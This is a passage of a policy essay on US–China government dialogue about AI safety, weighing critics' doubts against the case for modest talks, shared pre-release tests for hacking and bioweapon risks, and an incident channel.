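If a Chinese company delayed releasing its best model because the model had failed a hacking test that both governments recognised, that would be strong evidence that cooperation can limit misuse even when a country's industry depends on open models. If developers in both countries kept publishing stronger models without any shared test, Bessent's aim would become less realistic with each release.

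### Is talk without commitments worth having?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange of information, in which the governments neither trade concessions nor aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would compare methods. Neither would make promises that the other had to verify.

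James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable model for now, China Daily reported. He said the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

Critics object that such talks can continue for years without changing anything. One of the ChinaFile contributors, who was cautiously hopeful, summarised the critics' argument that Beijing has a long record of dissembling in military talks and arms control, and could use the dialogue as cover for complaints about export controls. The contributor replied that China had since paid more attention to AI safety, and that the Lima statement showed that limited agreements were possible. After the Beijing summit,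 CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* noted that the two sides seemed to have begun discussing a possible agreement on AI safety protocols but had not reached one.

McGuire thinks a dialogue could build useful relationships but would not change Beijing's views. He also thinks any agreement limiting Chinese AI would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to honour it. He cites leading Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. China also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement and a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, within a year of that crisis.

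That history supports modest talks more than McGuire allows. The hotline came before the test treaty and limited no weapons. If an AI disaster did frighten both governments into serious negotiations, those negotiations would start faster with officials who already knew each other and had agreed on some terms.

His point about verification is strong when it concerns what a company builds in secret, but it matters much less when officials only compare testing methods, because American experts can try a Chinese test themselves and see whether it works.

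In an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* [China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next], 2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but pointed out that the incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Abiri also saw an obstacle in an idea that had already become US government policy.

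Parts of this proposal should be acceptable to both governments. Bessent had already said he wanted to compare methods for testing models before release. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

The difficulty is that "must" implies a binding duty. Trump's executive order created a 30-day review before release, but companies take part voluntarily, according to ChinaFile. Welch described the American review as "nominally" voluntary, which suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse. China has issued dozens of documents on generative AI. Many concern controlling information, and some are binding. Beijing could therefore promise to impose a new duty on its developers more easily than the Trump administration could.

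A weaker version of Abiri's idea would avoid this problem. The two governments could agree on a short list of dangers for leading developers to test for, such as models helping people with hacking or biological weapons. China could make the tests compulsory, while the United States could include them in its voluntary review. This would fit Sheehan's parallel approach but give outsiders something to check, especially if companies published a summary of their results.

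Testing before release would not be enough by itself. Singer compares it to crash tests for cars but notes that models change after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities. Developers would have to repeat the tests, and the incident channel would still be useful.

All of this depends on regular meetings. China Daily reported that Sheehan told the Brookings audience a good result in November would be a structured, continuing dialogue or a way to discuss fast-moving incidents, and that Chan thought both were feasible. No separate November round was publicly known by 5 December.

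The case for talks without commitments would be much stronger if leading developers in both countries published results for the same dangers. If neither government changed what it asked of its own developers after several rounds of talks, McGuire's low opinion of dialogue on its own would be hard to dispute.
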